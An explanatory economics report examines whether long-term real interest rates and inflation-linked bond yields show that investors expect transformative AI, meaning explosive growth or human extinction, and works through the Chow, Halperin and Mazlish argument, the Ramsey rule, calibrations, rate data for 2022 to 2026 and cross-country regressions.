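# Real Interest Rates and Asset Prices as Forecasts of Transformative AI and Human Extinction

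## What is a real interest rate, and how can it contain a forecast?

The interest rate on a long loan depends partly on what lenders and borrowers expect of the years ahead, so economists sometimes use the rate to infer those expectations. Since January 2023 they have debated whether the rates on long-term government bonds show that investors don't expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world economy or end human life in the next few decades. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish opened the debate with an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers take both possibilities seriously. Their argument relies on the *real interest rate*, the yearly return on a loan after subtracting inflation.

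### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower, such as the US government, promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates to whoever holds the bond at the time. The bond's maturity is the time left until the last payment. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until the last payment.

Take a bond that makes a single payment of $100 a year from now. A buyer who pays $95 for it earns $5 on $95, a yield of about 5.3%. If the price drops to $90, the next buyer earns $10 on $90, or 11.1%. The payment is the same in both cases, so a lower price has to mean a higher yield. Over several years the return compounds. In Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a study of how bond yields moved around AI releases, the general relation for a bond that costs V today and pays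 one unit after h years is

y = V^(−1/h) − 1

where y is the yield. Long maturities magnify everything. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs about $62 at a yield of 1.6% and about $26 at a yield of 4.6%, so a rise of three percentage points destroys more than half its value. Traders measure this sensitivity by a bond's *duration*: roughly, the percentage by which its price falls when yields rise by one point.

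Daily market reports also show bond prices and yields moving in opposite directions. According to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the yield on the 30-year US government bond (a "Treasury") fell by 0.006 percentage points on November 23, 2026, or 0.6 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). The price rose by 3/32 of a dollar per $100 of face value. Those two changes imply a duration of about 15, half the maturity, because an ordinary Treasury pays interest before it matures.

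### Nominal and real rates

That 5.295% is a *nominal* rate, a return counted in dollars. Lenders care about what the dollars will buy. If someone lends $100 for a year at 5% and prices rise by 3%, the $105 they get back buys about what $102 bought at the start, so the real rate was about 2%. This subtraction is easy for last year, but nobody knows what inflation will be over the next 30 years, so a nominal yield combines expected inflation with everything else that affects it. Economists have tried to remove the inflation part with statistical models, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call most of the papers that rely on the resulting estimates uninformative.

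The yield on an inflation-linked bond measures the real interest rate directly, with no inflation forecast to subtract. In the United States, these bonds are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. Their principal (the sum lent) rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, as the notes to the St. Louis Fed's *30-Year 1.0% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 2/15/2049* explain, so the buyer earns a return in purchasing power. The U.S. Treasury's *Interest Rate Statistics* give an official real yield for each business day, calculated from closing bid prices for the most recently auctioned TIPS.

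EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) put the 10-year real yield at 2.91% on December 2, 2026, when the ordinary 10-year Treasury yielded 5.07%. The gap of 2.16 percentage points is roughly the yearly inflation rate at which a buyer would earn the same return from an inflation-protected Treasury as from an ordinary one.

TIPS yields are imperfect measures of the real rate. They include some compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling quickly, and they are affected by quirks in the bonds' design. Chow and colleagues acknowledge these problems but still use the raw yields. That seems reasonable for judging whether rates should be several percentage points higher, but much less so for interpreting differences of a few basis points.

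### Why the rich and the doomed do not save

People mostly prefer a steady standard of living to being poor now and rich later, because *marginal utility*, the benefit of one more unit of consumption, shrinks as a person gets richer. An extra $1,000 helps a medical student more than it will help her once she is a surgeon, so she borrows as a student and saves for retirement as a surgeon. Economists use the term *consumption smoothing* for saving less when one expects to be richer later and more when one expects to be poorer.

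Now suppose everyone expects to be far richer in ten years. Like the student, they would all want to borrow, or at least stop saving. But every loan needs a lender, and the world as a whole cannot consume the next decade's output today. Borrowers compete for the few people still willing to lend, and the interest rate rises until lending is attractive again. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compared savings to apples, whose price goes up when the supply shrinks.

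The expectation of death has the same effect. A person who will be dead next year and has no heirs gains nothing by saving, and human extinction would leave no heirs. Chow and colleagues give the extreme example of an even chance that humanity dies out within a year, with incomes unchanged if it survives. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest would then expect to repay $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay or collect the loan. Borrowing would remain attractive until the repayment reached $20, which is a real interest rate of 100%.

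In the simple theory, a risk that AI kills everyone raises real interest rates, because people have less reason to save. A disaster that left survivors poorer would give people more reason to save, and this *precautionary saving* pushes rates down. The broader possibility that AI goes badly therefore has no clear implication for interest rates.

Halperin notes that demand from borrowers also raises the real interest rate. Companies that expect large profits from AI borrow to build data centres, and he gives the example of a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. This borrowing would raise the rate even if households had not thought about AI at all.

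The choice of maturity matters because a bond's yield can only reflect what people expect to happen before the bond matures. The interviewer, David Beckworth, asked Halperin whether the eventual death of the universe should already make interest rates enormous. Halperin answered that it should, but only on a loan long enough to reach that far. Very short loans are also a poor guide. Over a year or two, a central bank that holds real rates too high slows the economy, so high rates can go with low growth. Expected growth should raise rates only over longer periods, when that effect has faded. The debate therefore concerns rates at 10, 30 or even 50 years.

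### Why a price might be a good forecast

All of this assumes that bond traders have thought about AI and traded on their conclusions. The usual justification is the *efficient market hypothesis*, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market consistently. Traders who have good reason to think a bond is overpriced can profit by selling it, and their selling lowers the price until it reflects what they know.

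Chow and colleagues make a fairly modest claim. They grant that today's price is almost certainly wrong, but argue that nobody knows in which direction. They also offer anecdotes. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices seem to have pointed to the responsible supplier before any definitive information was public. In 1954, after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461% while those in producers of other candidate metals had barely moved. He correctly concluded that the bomb contained lithium, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper.

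These examples concern shares in particular firms and facts that some people already knew. But no one today knows when AI will transform the economy, and a trader with a forecast for the 2050s may wait decades to be proved right. Chow and colleagues list tests of market forecasts over longer horizons among the work still to be done.

They also raise a logical difficulty from the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 work. To say that a price is wrong, one needs to know the right price, which comes from a model. Any test of market efficiency therefore tests both the market and the model, and a mismatch does not show which of them failed. Economists call this the *joint hypothesis problem*. If real rates look too low for a world on the edge of an AI revolution, investors may have overlooked the revolution, or the theory that connects revolutions to interest rates may be mistaken.

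### The argument of January 2023

"Transformative AI" has a narrower meaning in this debate than it did originally, when it covered any AI with at least as profound an effect on humanity as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the working paper that grew out of the essay, instead defines two cases. *Aligned* transformative AI is technology that causes the world economy to grow by more than 30% a year, and *unaligned* AI is technology that causes human extinction.

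An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The 30% threshold comes from a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, who called growth at this pace "explosive". Both cases are defined by results, not by how capable the AI is. An AI that outperformed every human expert and raised growth to 5% would astonish economists, Halperin included, but would still fall far short of the definition. Halperin adds that 5% growth would be hard to infer from interest rates.

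With the terms in place, the argument of the essay is short.

1. Transformative AI would bring either explosive growth or extinction.
2. People who expect to be very rich, or dead, have little reason to save. If investors gave either outcome a high probability within the next 30 years, 30-year real interest rates would be high today, by about three percentage points on the timelines (estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive) that the essay takes as its baseline.
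3. Long-term real rates are low. The 30-year US rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year and dipping below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which means that the buyers agreed to lose purchasing power every year for half a century.
4. So investors, taken together, do not give a high probability to either outcome over the next 30 to 50 years.

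The argument works whether people expect AI to bring growth or extinction, because both expectations push the real rate in the same direction. This is not true of share prices, since extinction would make shares worthless while growth might make them more valuable.

Chow and colleagues see two possible conclusions. The first is that investors are right and timelines are long, in which case people who expect transformative AI within ten years should take the bond market as evidence against their view. The second is that investors are wrong and real rates are too low. Anyone who recognizes this can then bet on a rise in rates, and a philanthropist can borrow cheaply now and spend the money while it can still do some good.

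Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, with an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise in rates would cut their value by around 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that sensitivity comes from bonds with over ten years to run, so the essay puts the loss from a rise confined to long-term rates at roughly $1 trillion. The essay doubts that professional traders would pass up so much money, and it leans towards the first conclusion. It calls the argument the best "outside view" on AI timelines, meaning evidence that does not depend on a detailed theory of how AI will develop, but presents it as one model to weigh among several.

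The working paper appeared in November 2023 and has been revised since; Andrews and Farboodi cite a version of June 2026. The 10-year and 30-year real rates both stood at 1.6% at the end of 2022. By March 2026 the 30-year rate had reached 2.75%, which Halperin described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Rates then kept rising. The 10-year real rate averaged 2.04% in May and 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, and reached 2.91% in early December. Step 3 is therefore weaker than it was when the essay came out. But real rates are still below 5%, which they never exceeded in the essay's data, and a rise of a percentage point or so has many possible causes besides AI.

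Critics have mostly disputed the other steps. Some argue that a bet on transformative AI pays out only when the winner is dead or too rich to care, so investors who see it coming have little reason to keep trading until prices reflect it. Others fault the model. A paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes an economy in which AI dramatically speeds up growth and interest rates fall.

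## How high would real rates be if investors expected transformative AI?

The essay estimates that its baseline timelines should raise the 30-year real rate by about three percentage points. This estimate comes from an equation, central to most economic models of saving, that describes a single decision. Anyone who disputes the estimate needs to identify which part of the equation they disagree with.

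### One unit now, or 1 + r units next year

A saver consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. She is deciding whether to give up one unit of consumption now and lend it at the real rate r, which would give her 1 + r units next year.

An investor who saves one unit today gives up its marginal utility, u′(C₀), and gets 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁) when she consumes it. She discounts this benefit for two reasons. People care a little less about next year merely because it is later, so she divides by 1 + ρ, where ρ is her rate of *time preference*. She also may not be alive to consume it, so she multiplies by 1 − δ, where δ is the *extinction hazard*, the chance that humanity dies out within the year.

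As long as the benefit exceeds the cost, she lends more. Lending makes her poorer this year and richer next year, so each further unit costs her more and gains her less. She stops when the two are equal:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ)/(1 + ρ) × E[u′(C₁)]

Economists call this the *Euler equation*. The E stands for an average over the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

A single saver takes the real interest rate r as given and adjusts her consumption, but humanity as a whole has much less room to adjust, so r has to change instead. In their working paper, Chow and colleagues simplify by holding the path of consumption fixed and solving for r.

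That requires a formula for marginal utility. The usual choice is u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ is the *curvature*, or how fast marginal utility falls as consumption grows. With γ = 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values one more unit half as much. With γ = 2, she values it a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a known rate g, the Euler equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

and when all the rates are small, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

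r = ρ + δ + γg

This is the *Ramsey rule*, with the extinction hazard written out separately. Impatience, danger and growth all raise the real rate. (The sources write it with other letters. The essay uses σ for γ, while the working paper uses σ for 1/γ and includes the risk of death in ρ.)

With γ = 1, one percentage point of annual extinction risk raises the real rate as much as one percentage point of growth. With γ = 2, the effect of growth doubles, while the effect of extinction risk stays the same. Economists disagree considerably about γ. The working paper's range for 1/γ corresponds to γ between 0.5 and 5.

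### Thirty-one percent and one hundred percent

Chow and colleagues illustrate the scale of the effect with an example that ignores extinction and sets time preference at 1% and γ at 1. The Ramsey rule then gives a real rate of 1 + 2 = 3% at 2% growth, and 1 + 30 = 31% at 30% growth, the threshold for aligned transformative AI.

The size of the rise in real rates depends heavily on γ, but the rise is large even when γ is low. At γ = 0.5, the same jump in growth raises the rate from 2% to 16%. At γ = 5, it raises the rate from 11% to 151%. But an 11% real rate in an ordinary economy is unlike anything investors have known, which is a reason to doubt so high a γ in so simple a model.

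The previous section considered an even chance of human extinction within a year. With no time preference and no growth, the Euler equation then reduces to 1 + r = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so r is 100%. The additive rule would give only 50%, because it is an approximation for small numbers. At a hazard of 1% a year, the rule gives 1% and the exact answer is 1.01%.

Both examples involve one-year loans. A 30-year rate depends on growth over all 30 years, so the timing of the boom matters. Suppose everyone knew that growth would stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 30%. Growth over the 30 years would average about 11% a year, and the 30-year real rate would be about 12%. The 10-year and 20-year rates would still be 3%, because those loans end before growth rises.

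### What uncertainty takes away

Nobody knows any of this for sure, and uncertainty lowers the rate. This is because the Euler equation averages marginal utilities rather than growth rates. Marginal utility is higher in poorer futures, so those futures get more weight than their probability alone would give them.

A few hypothetical economies show how strong the effect can be. Each has expected growth of 30% next year, with ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

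| Possible growth next year | Real rate |
|---|---|
| 30% for certain | 31% |
| 0% or 60%, equally likely | 24% |
| −20% or +80%, equally likely | 12% |
| −40% or +100%, equally likely | −7% |

In the last economy, people expect, on average, the fastest growth in history, yet they are willing to lend at a negative real interest rate. They have an even chance of doubling their consumption or losing 40% of it, and the possible loss matters more to them than the possible gain. They therefore save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down.

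When growth follows a bell curve (strictly, when the logarithm of consumption does), the effect takes a simple form:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

Here v is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. In normal times the last term hardly matters. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the term lowers the rate by 0.02 points at γ = 1. If AI raised the standard deviation to 20 points, the term would lower the rate by 2 points at γ = 1 and 8 points at γ = 2. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the 2026 version of the working paper also allows that AI may increase precautionary saving, and so lower real rates, by making future consumption less certain.

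The model in Wachter and Wachter (2026), *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, suggests that uncertainty about growth could hold down real rates substantially. They work out what growth would justify the sums that big technology firms are investing in AI, and get expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk around it. Without uncertainty, the Ramsey rule at γ = 1 implies that a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the real rate by five percentage points, but in their model the safe rate rises by only about half a point. The model sets risk aversion separately, at 3, so its savers dislike risk more strongly than the basic formula allows.

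This result limits the scope of the interest-rate argument. Halperin concedes that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates, and a risky 7% might be nearly as hard. The argument works only for much faster growth or for extinction, where the offset from precautionary saving disappears because savings don't help people who are dead.

### The calibration of 2023

Chow and colleagues put the pieces together in a model with uncertain timing and an uncertain outcome. Its inputs are these.

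- **Timing.** Each year brings some chance that transformative AI arrives: 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. These are smoothed versions of forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when computers would match it.
- **Outcome.** If transformative AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is misaligned and humanity dies out. This was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
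- **Growth.** The economy grows at 1.8% a year until arrival and, if AI is aligned, at 30% a year from then on.
- **Preferences.** Time preference is 1% and γ = 1.

The yearly chances add up to about 45% by 2043 and about 64% over the full 30 years. The total passes 50% around 2045, slightly later than the median of 2040 that Cotra gave in 2022.

Without transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every maturity, with 1% coming from impatience and 1.8% from growth. With transformative AI, the 30-year rate is 5.9%, and this increase of about three points is the one used in the essay's argument.

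The effect is not larger because buyers value a 30-year bond almost entirely for the futures in which AI has not arrived. The bond pays the same single unit in every future in which anyone survives, but that unit is worth less to people who are richer. If transformative AI never arrives, people in year 30 are 1.7 times as rich as today. If aligned AI arrives in year 10, they are about 227 times as rich, and one more unit does them less than a hundredth as much good. A boom can at most make the payment worthless, and beyond that point faster growth does not change the bond's price. Putting average growth straight into the Ramsey rule would therefore overstate the rate. On these inputs the economy would spend more than a quarter of the next 30 years, on average, in an explosive boom, and the resulting average growth of about 9% a year would imply a rate of around 10%.

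In the essay, raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate surprisingly little, from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a future payment is worth almost nothing to investors whether they expect to be dead or extremely rich. For a given view of when AI will arrive, investors' views on whether it will kill everyone therefore barely affect the rate.

Timelines matter far more. The Future Fund had also published three probabilities for arrival by 2043, and Chow and colleagues scale Cotra's yearly probabilities up or down to match each one. A 10% chance by 2043 raises the 30-year rate by 0.5 percentage points, a 20% chance by 1.1 points, and a 45% chance, the baseline, by about 3 points. They then test the shorter timelines of some AI researchers. A 50% chance by 2032, with the same yearly probability afterwards, raises the rate by 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 raises it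 by 13.0 points.

The model gets the level of real rates wrong, giving 2.8% for a world without transformative AI when the actual 30-year rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues reply that simple models of this kind are known to predict rates that are too high, that precautionary saving would bring the level down, and that the difference between the two scenarios is the informative part. The working paper gives some support for this. In one standard model, where households face income risks they cannot insure, the real rate is lower by a constant, but an extra point of growth still raises it by γ points. Chow and colleagues also consider a model of overlapping generations, in which the young save for their old age, and the coefficient on growth is also 1 when γ is 1.

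The defence works only if whatever pulls down the level of real rates stays constant when people start to expect transformative AI. It fails if that expectation also makes growth more uncertain. The essay tests this by adding a 20% chance that the economy stops growing at some point before 2053, which shrinks the rise in real rates from three percentage points to 2.1. But stagnation would leave people no poorer than they were. A chance that AI makes many bondholders worse off would shrink the rise more.

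Some models give larger effects. In Maresca's (2025) model, households value wealth for more than its returns, because those that own more when the technology arrives do better afterwards. Competition for wealth raises one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. The rise could therefore be anywhere from half a percentage point to more than ten, depending on the model and how its author defines transformative AI. Three points is a reasonable central estimate under the essay's own definition, but a poor one for anything milder.

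### A shortcut

The calibrated model needs a spreadsheet, but a one-line formula closely approximates its results. The formula is this report's own simplification, and Chow and colleagues do not use it.

The calculation starts from the *stochastic discount factor*, M, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in each possible future. In Andrews and Farboodi's notation, a bond that pays one unit after h years costs E[M], the average of M over all futures. They point out that M would be zero after extinction, and perhaps also in an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything.

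Now let q be the chance that transformative AI arrives within T years, and suppose that money is worth nothing once it has. A T-year bond then has value only in the remaining futures, which have probability 1 − q. Its price falls to 1 − q times what it would have been, and its yield rises by about

−ln(1 − q) / T

The table compares this with the essay's results. Its second column extends each timeline to the full 30 years of the bond.

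| Timeline | Chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate, model of Chow and colleagues | Rise by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 45% by 2043 (baseline) | 64% | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

The shortcut formula gives rates that are a little too high each time because it treats money as worthless from the moment AI arrives. In the essay's model, someone one year into the boom is 30% richer and still has plenty of use for more money. If AI is certain to be misaligned, money does become worthless on arrival, so the formula should match the model exactly once the yields are compounded yearly. With a baseline of 2.8%, the formula gives 6.3%, which is the essay's figure.

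Under the formula, the effect on a bond's yield depends heavily on its maturity. A 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next five years, with no chance afterwards, would add 4.5 points to the yield on a five-year bond, 2.2 points at ten years and 0.7 at thirty. Someone who expects transformative AI very soon should therefore look at medium maturities as well as the longest ones, though central banks have more influence over medium-term yields.

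The result depends heavily on how much AI is assumed to raise consumption. Suppose AI only doubled everyone's consumption relative to what it would otherwise have been. At γ = 1, an extra dollar would be worth half as much to people after AI arrived, and the baseline timeline would add only 1.3 percentage points to real rates instead of 3.4. Even a doubling of the world's living standards might therefore be hard to distinguish in the bond market from the effect of sustained large budget deficits.

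### Actual rates from 2022 to late 2026

At the end of 2022, the actual 30-year rate was 1.6%, while the model's was 5.9%. After allowing for the model's error of 1.2 points in the level of the rate, the gap was still about three points, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI on Cotra's timeline or sooner.

Real rates have risen a good deal since. In the monthly averages of the Federal Reserve's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, published on FRED, the 30-year real yield rose from its lowest point, −0.44% in November 2021, to 1.40% in December 2022. (The essay's 1.6% is for the last day of that year.) The yield reached 2.48% in October 2023, fell below 2% in September 2024, and had risen to 2.73% by May 2026. On August 20, 2026, the Treasury auctioned a 30-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of 2.973%,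 the highest in nearly 25 years according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The bond's price, before adjustment for inflation, had fallen by about a tenth since February, when it yielded 2.473%. The yield was still about 2.95% on September 24, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026).

The 10-year real rate has nearly caught up. It averaged 2.18% in June and 2.78% in October, according to the St. Louis Fed, and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports a further rise by early December.

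The 30-year rate rose by 3.4 percentage points between its 2021 low and the August 2026 auction, as much as the calibrated model predicts it would if investors believed Cotra's timeline. Have investors come to believe that timeline?

Investors probably have not come to expect transformative AI, or at least the size of the rise in real rates is weak evidence that they have. Almost two thirds of the rise came before the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chow and colleagues attribute that part to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, and they describe the late-2022 rate of 1.6% as roughly a return to the level before Covid. Measured from that level, the increase is about 1.4 percentage points, less than half the rise implied by the baseline.

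Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in 10-year Treasury yields between late February and September 2026 came from real rates rather than expected inflation. That is consistent with investors expecting transformative AI, but Tipswatch attributes the higher real yields mainly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Some of the corporate borrowing pays for data centres, so part of the rise may come from investment in AI.

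Comparing maturities helps a little in explaining why rates rose over the summer of 2026. A 30-year rate is roughly an average of the rate for the first ten years and the rate for the following twenty, so the later rate can be calculated from the 10-year and 30-year rates. In May 2026 the 10-year rate averaged 2.04% and the 30-year rate 2.73%, which implies about 3.1% for years 11 to 30. The September figures, 2.64% and 2.95%, also imply about 3.1%, so the increase was in the rate for the first ten years. War, inflation and central banks would produce this pattern, as would a sudden belief that transformative AI is very near, but it does not fit a growing expectation of an AI boom in the 2040s.

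Over the longer period, the implied rate for years 11 to 30 has risen too. It was 1.6% at the end of 2022, when the 10-year and 30-year rates were both 1.6%, and is now about 1.5 points higher. Monetary policy can't easily explain a change in rates that far ahead.

Many estimates of the *natural rate of interest*, or r-star, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. R-star is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, look for the cause with four models that estimate r-star daily from bond prices, after removing the extra return that investors demand for holding long bonds. In their sample, which ends in 2025, they attribute about a fifth of the increase to news about government deficits and find no contribution from Federal Reserve meetings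 or the release of new AI models. They call the rise a puzzle. They also allow that investors may learn about AI too gradually for a study of particular dates to detect, so AI remains a possible but unconfirmed cause.

In a February 2026 speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr linked AI to higher real rates. He expects AI to increase investment and to lead people who foresee higher earnings to save less, which is a mild form of the consumption-smoothing argument. Barr had raised his own estimate of r-star because of higher productivity, but only "modestly".

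In a Mercatus Center interview on March 31, 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, Halperin still said that rates were nowhere near what they would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe. He thought investors expected no transformation in the next five or ten years, and perhaps none in the next twenty. He considered growth of 30% quite possible in the longer run, if AI comes close to automating all human labour. By the essay's own figures, an even chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate. The rate has risen by about 0.2 points since March, which is too little to overturn his conclusion.

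Some prominent forecasts now have much shorter timelines than Cotra's. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported a provisional estimate by Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. If "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) immediately set off explosive growth or extinction, the shortcut would add at least 10.5 percentage points to the 10-year rate. But Legg's forecast is about AI capabilities, and 30% growth might come years after such a system, if at all.

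In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is closer to the event in the essay, but still not the same. By the shortcut, investors who shared this median and took full automation to mean growth of 30% a year would demand about five extra percentage points at every maturity. Adding this to the model's 2.8% gives a real rate of nearly 8%.

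## Have growth and mortal danger moved interest rates and saving in the past?

All these estimates assume that real rates rise when investors expect rapid growth or extinction. Economists can check the growth assumption against several decades of bond yields. The evidence on danger is thinner and mostly concerns how much people save, because nobody has ever traded bonds under a known risk of human extinction.

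### Bond yields and later growth

Chow and colleagues first plot the yield on 10-year inflation-linked bonds on the last trading day of each year against the country's average growth over the next ten years. Their data begin in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US. For the UK and the US, they repeat this over 15 and 20 years. In all three charts, higher yields came before faster growth.

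In the ten-year data, an extra percentage point of real yield went with about an extra point of annual growth. A straight line through those data gives a growth forecast of 2.6% a year for the US real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for the British rate of −0.2%. For the 2.91% yield on 10-year TIPS on December 2, 2026, the same line gives growth of about 4% a year until 2036.

Chow and colleagues say that such forecasts take the line far too seriously, and the small sample supports their criticism. Their growth figures stop in 2022, so the last usable yield is from the end of 2012, and the ten-year chart can have only about 80 points. Those points overlap heavily, since growth from 2001 to 2010, for example, shares nine of its ten years with growth from 2002 to 2011. The four countries together provide about ten decades that don't overlap, and even those aren't independent, because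 the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together.

To get a larger sample, Chow and colleagues also compare nominal 10-year yields with later growth in nominal GDP (output at current prices) across 39 mostly rich countries, with data going back to 1954. The two again rise together, but Chow and colleagues rightly consider this much weaker evidence. High inflation pushes up both nominal yields and nominal GDP growth, so the two would rise together even if real rates had nothing to do with real growth.

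### Bond yields and forecast growth

Yields depend on what investors expect, so growth forecasts are a better test than the growth that followed. The working paper uses professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts, which Consensus Economics collects for 89 countries. The results below come from the November 1, 2023 version, which is marked preliminary.

Chow and colleagues fit the equation

r = α + β × E(g)

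where E(g) is forecast growth over the next ten years. If the Ramsey rule held exactly, β would equal γ. They measure r in two ways. For 14 countries they have yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the larger group they take ordinary 10-year yields and subtract the inflation that the forecasters expect. In both cases they also subtract an estimate of the government's default risk, based on what investors pay to insure against a default.

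The table gives their results for GDP growth forecasts. R² is the share of the variation in real rates that the forecasts account for.

| Comparison | β, inflation-linked bonds | R² | Observations | β, ordinary yields minus forecast inflation | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.21 | 418 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 2,036 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.06 | 389 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 1,945 |
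| Change over two years | 0.41 | 0.03 | 293 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1,546 |
| Change over five years | 0.40 | 0.03 | 183 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 1,009 |

Forecasts of consumption growth, which are closer to the theory, give similar coefficients. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions on changes most, because a constant error in a country's measured real rate drops out when they subtract one year's rate from another's. Across both kinds of forecast, their twelve estimates of β from changes range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. Eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level and the other at the 10% level.

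An average of 0.53 is about half the value of γ in the essay's model, but using 0.5 instead of 1 only cuts the predicted rise in the 30-year rate from about three percentage points to roughly two and a half. The value of γ hardly matters because the boom in the model is so extreme. Even at γ = 0.5, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 1/15 as much to someone 227 times as rich.

The low R² is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer a forecast from a bond yield. In the regressions on changes it never exceeds 0.10, so at least nine tenths of the movement in real rates comes from something other than revised growth forecasts. A half-point rise in real rates could therefore have many causes besides higher expected growth. Chow and colleagues answer that growth on the scale of transformative AI would outweigh all the other influences. That may be true, but their regressions can't confirm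 it. To limit the effect of outliers, they dropped every case in which a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though they report that the coefficients stay positive when those cases are included. A jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would be 56 times that cutoff.

The regressions also don't establish that growth expectations cause high rates. In 2023, Chow and colleagues planned to test this using announcements of new patents, which might raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to saving, but they had not finished that part of the paper. By December 2024 they had retitled it *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* and stated in the abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, summarizing the 2026 version, describe its cross-country result as a positive correlation.

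### Why other economists found a weak link or none

Most earlier work found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list five such studies: Hansen and Seshadri (2013), Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019) and Rogoff and colleagues (2024). These studies used shorter-term interest rates, a different stand-in for expected inflation, or both. Short-term rates are a poor test of the theory because, as explained in the first section, a central bank that holds them high also slows the economy.

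The dispute over expected inflation is more technical. Without inflation-linked bonds, economists have to estimate how much inflation investors expected, often from past inflation. According to Chow and colleagues, Lunsford and West used past inflation, as did Borio and his co-authors.

Subtracting past inflation from a bond's yield misstates the real interest rate when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, US consumer prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but inflation was falling fast and professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. For a one-year bond yielding 5%, subtracting past inflation gives a real rate of 1.3%, while subtracting forecast inflation gives 2.3%. That gap of one percentage point is as large as the differences in growth that these studies try to explain.

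Default risk distorts the oldest data on real interest rates. Klement's *Another Look at the Long Term Trend* describes a study of real rates that reaches back before the founding of the Bank of England in 1694. Higher growth tended to go with lower real rates, but a more careful statistical analysis found no long-term link. Chow and colleagues doubt that such long series measure a risk-free rate. In one series, by the historian Paul Schmelzing, real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to fear that governments would not repay. If governments became safer borrowers over the centuries as growth picked up, measured rates could fall even if growth itself was pushing them up.

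This is a good reason to distrust the old evidence, but measurement doesn't explain everything. In levels, β is 0.60 with inflation-linked bonds and only 0.19 in the larger sample. Chow and colleagues attribute much of the difference to noisy estimates of inflation and default risk, especially in emerging markets. But random errors in the real rate would scatter the points around the line without making it flatter. Either the errors are related to growth, or the growth forecasts are unreliable, or the link between growth and real rates really is weaker in those countries.

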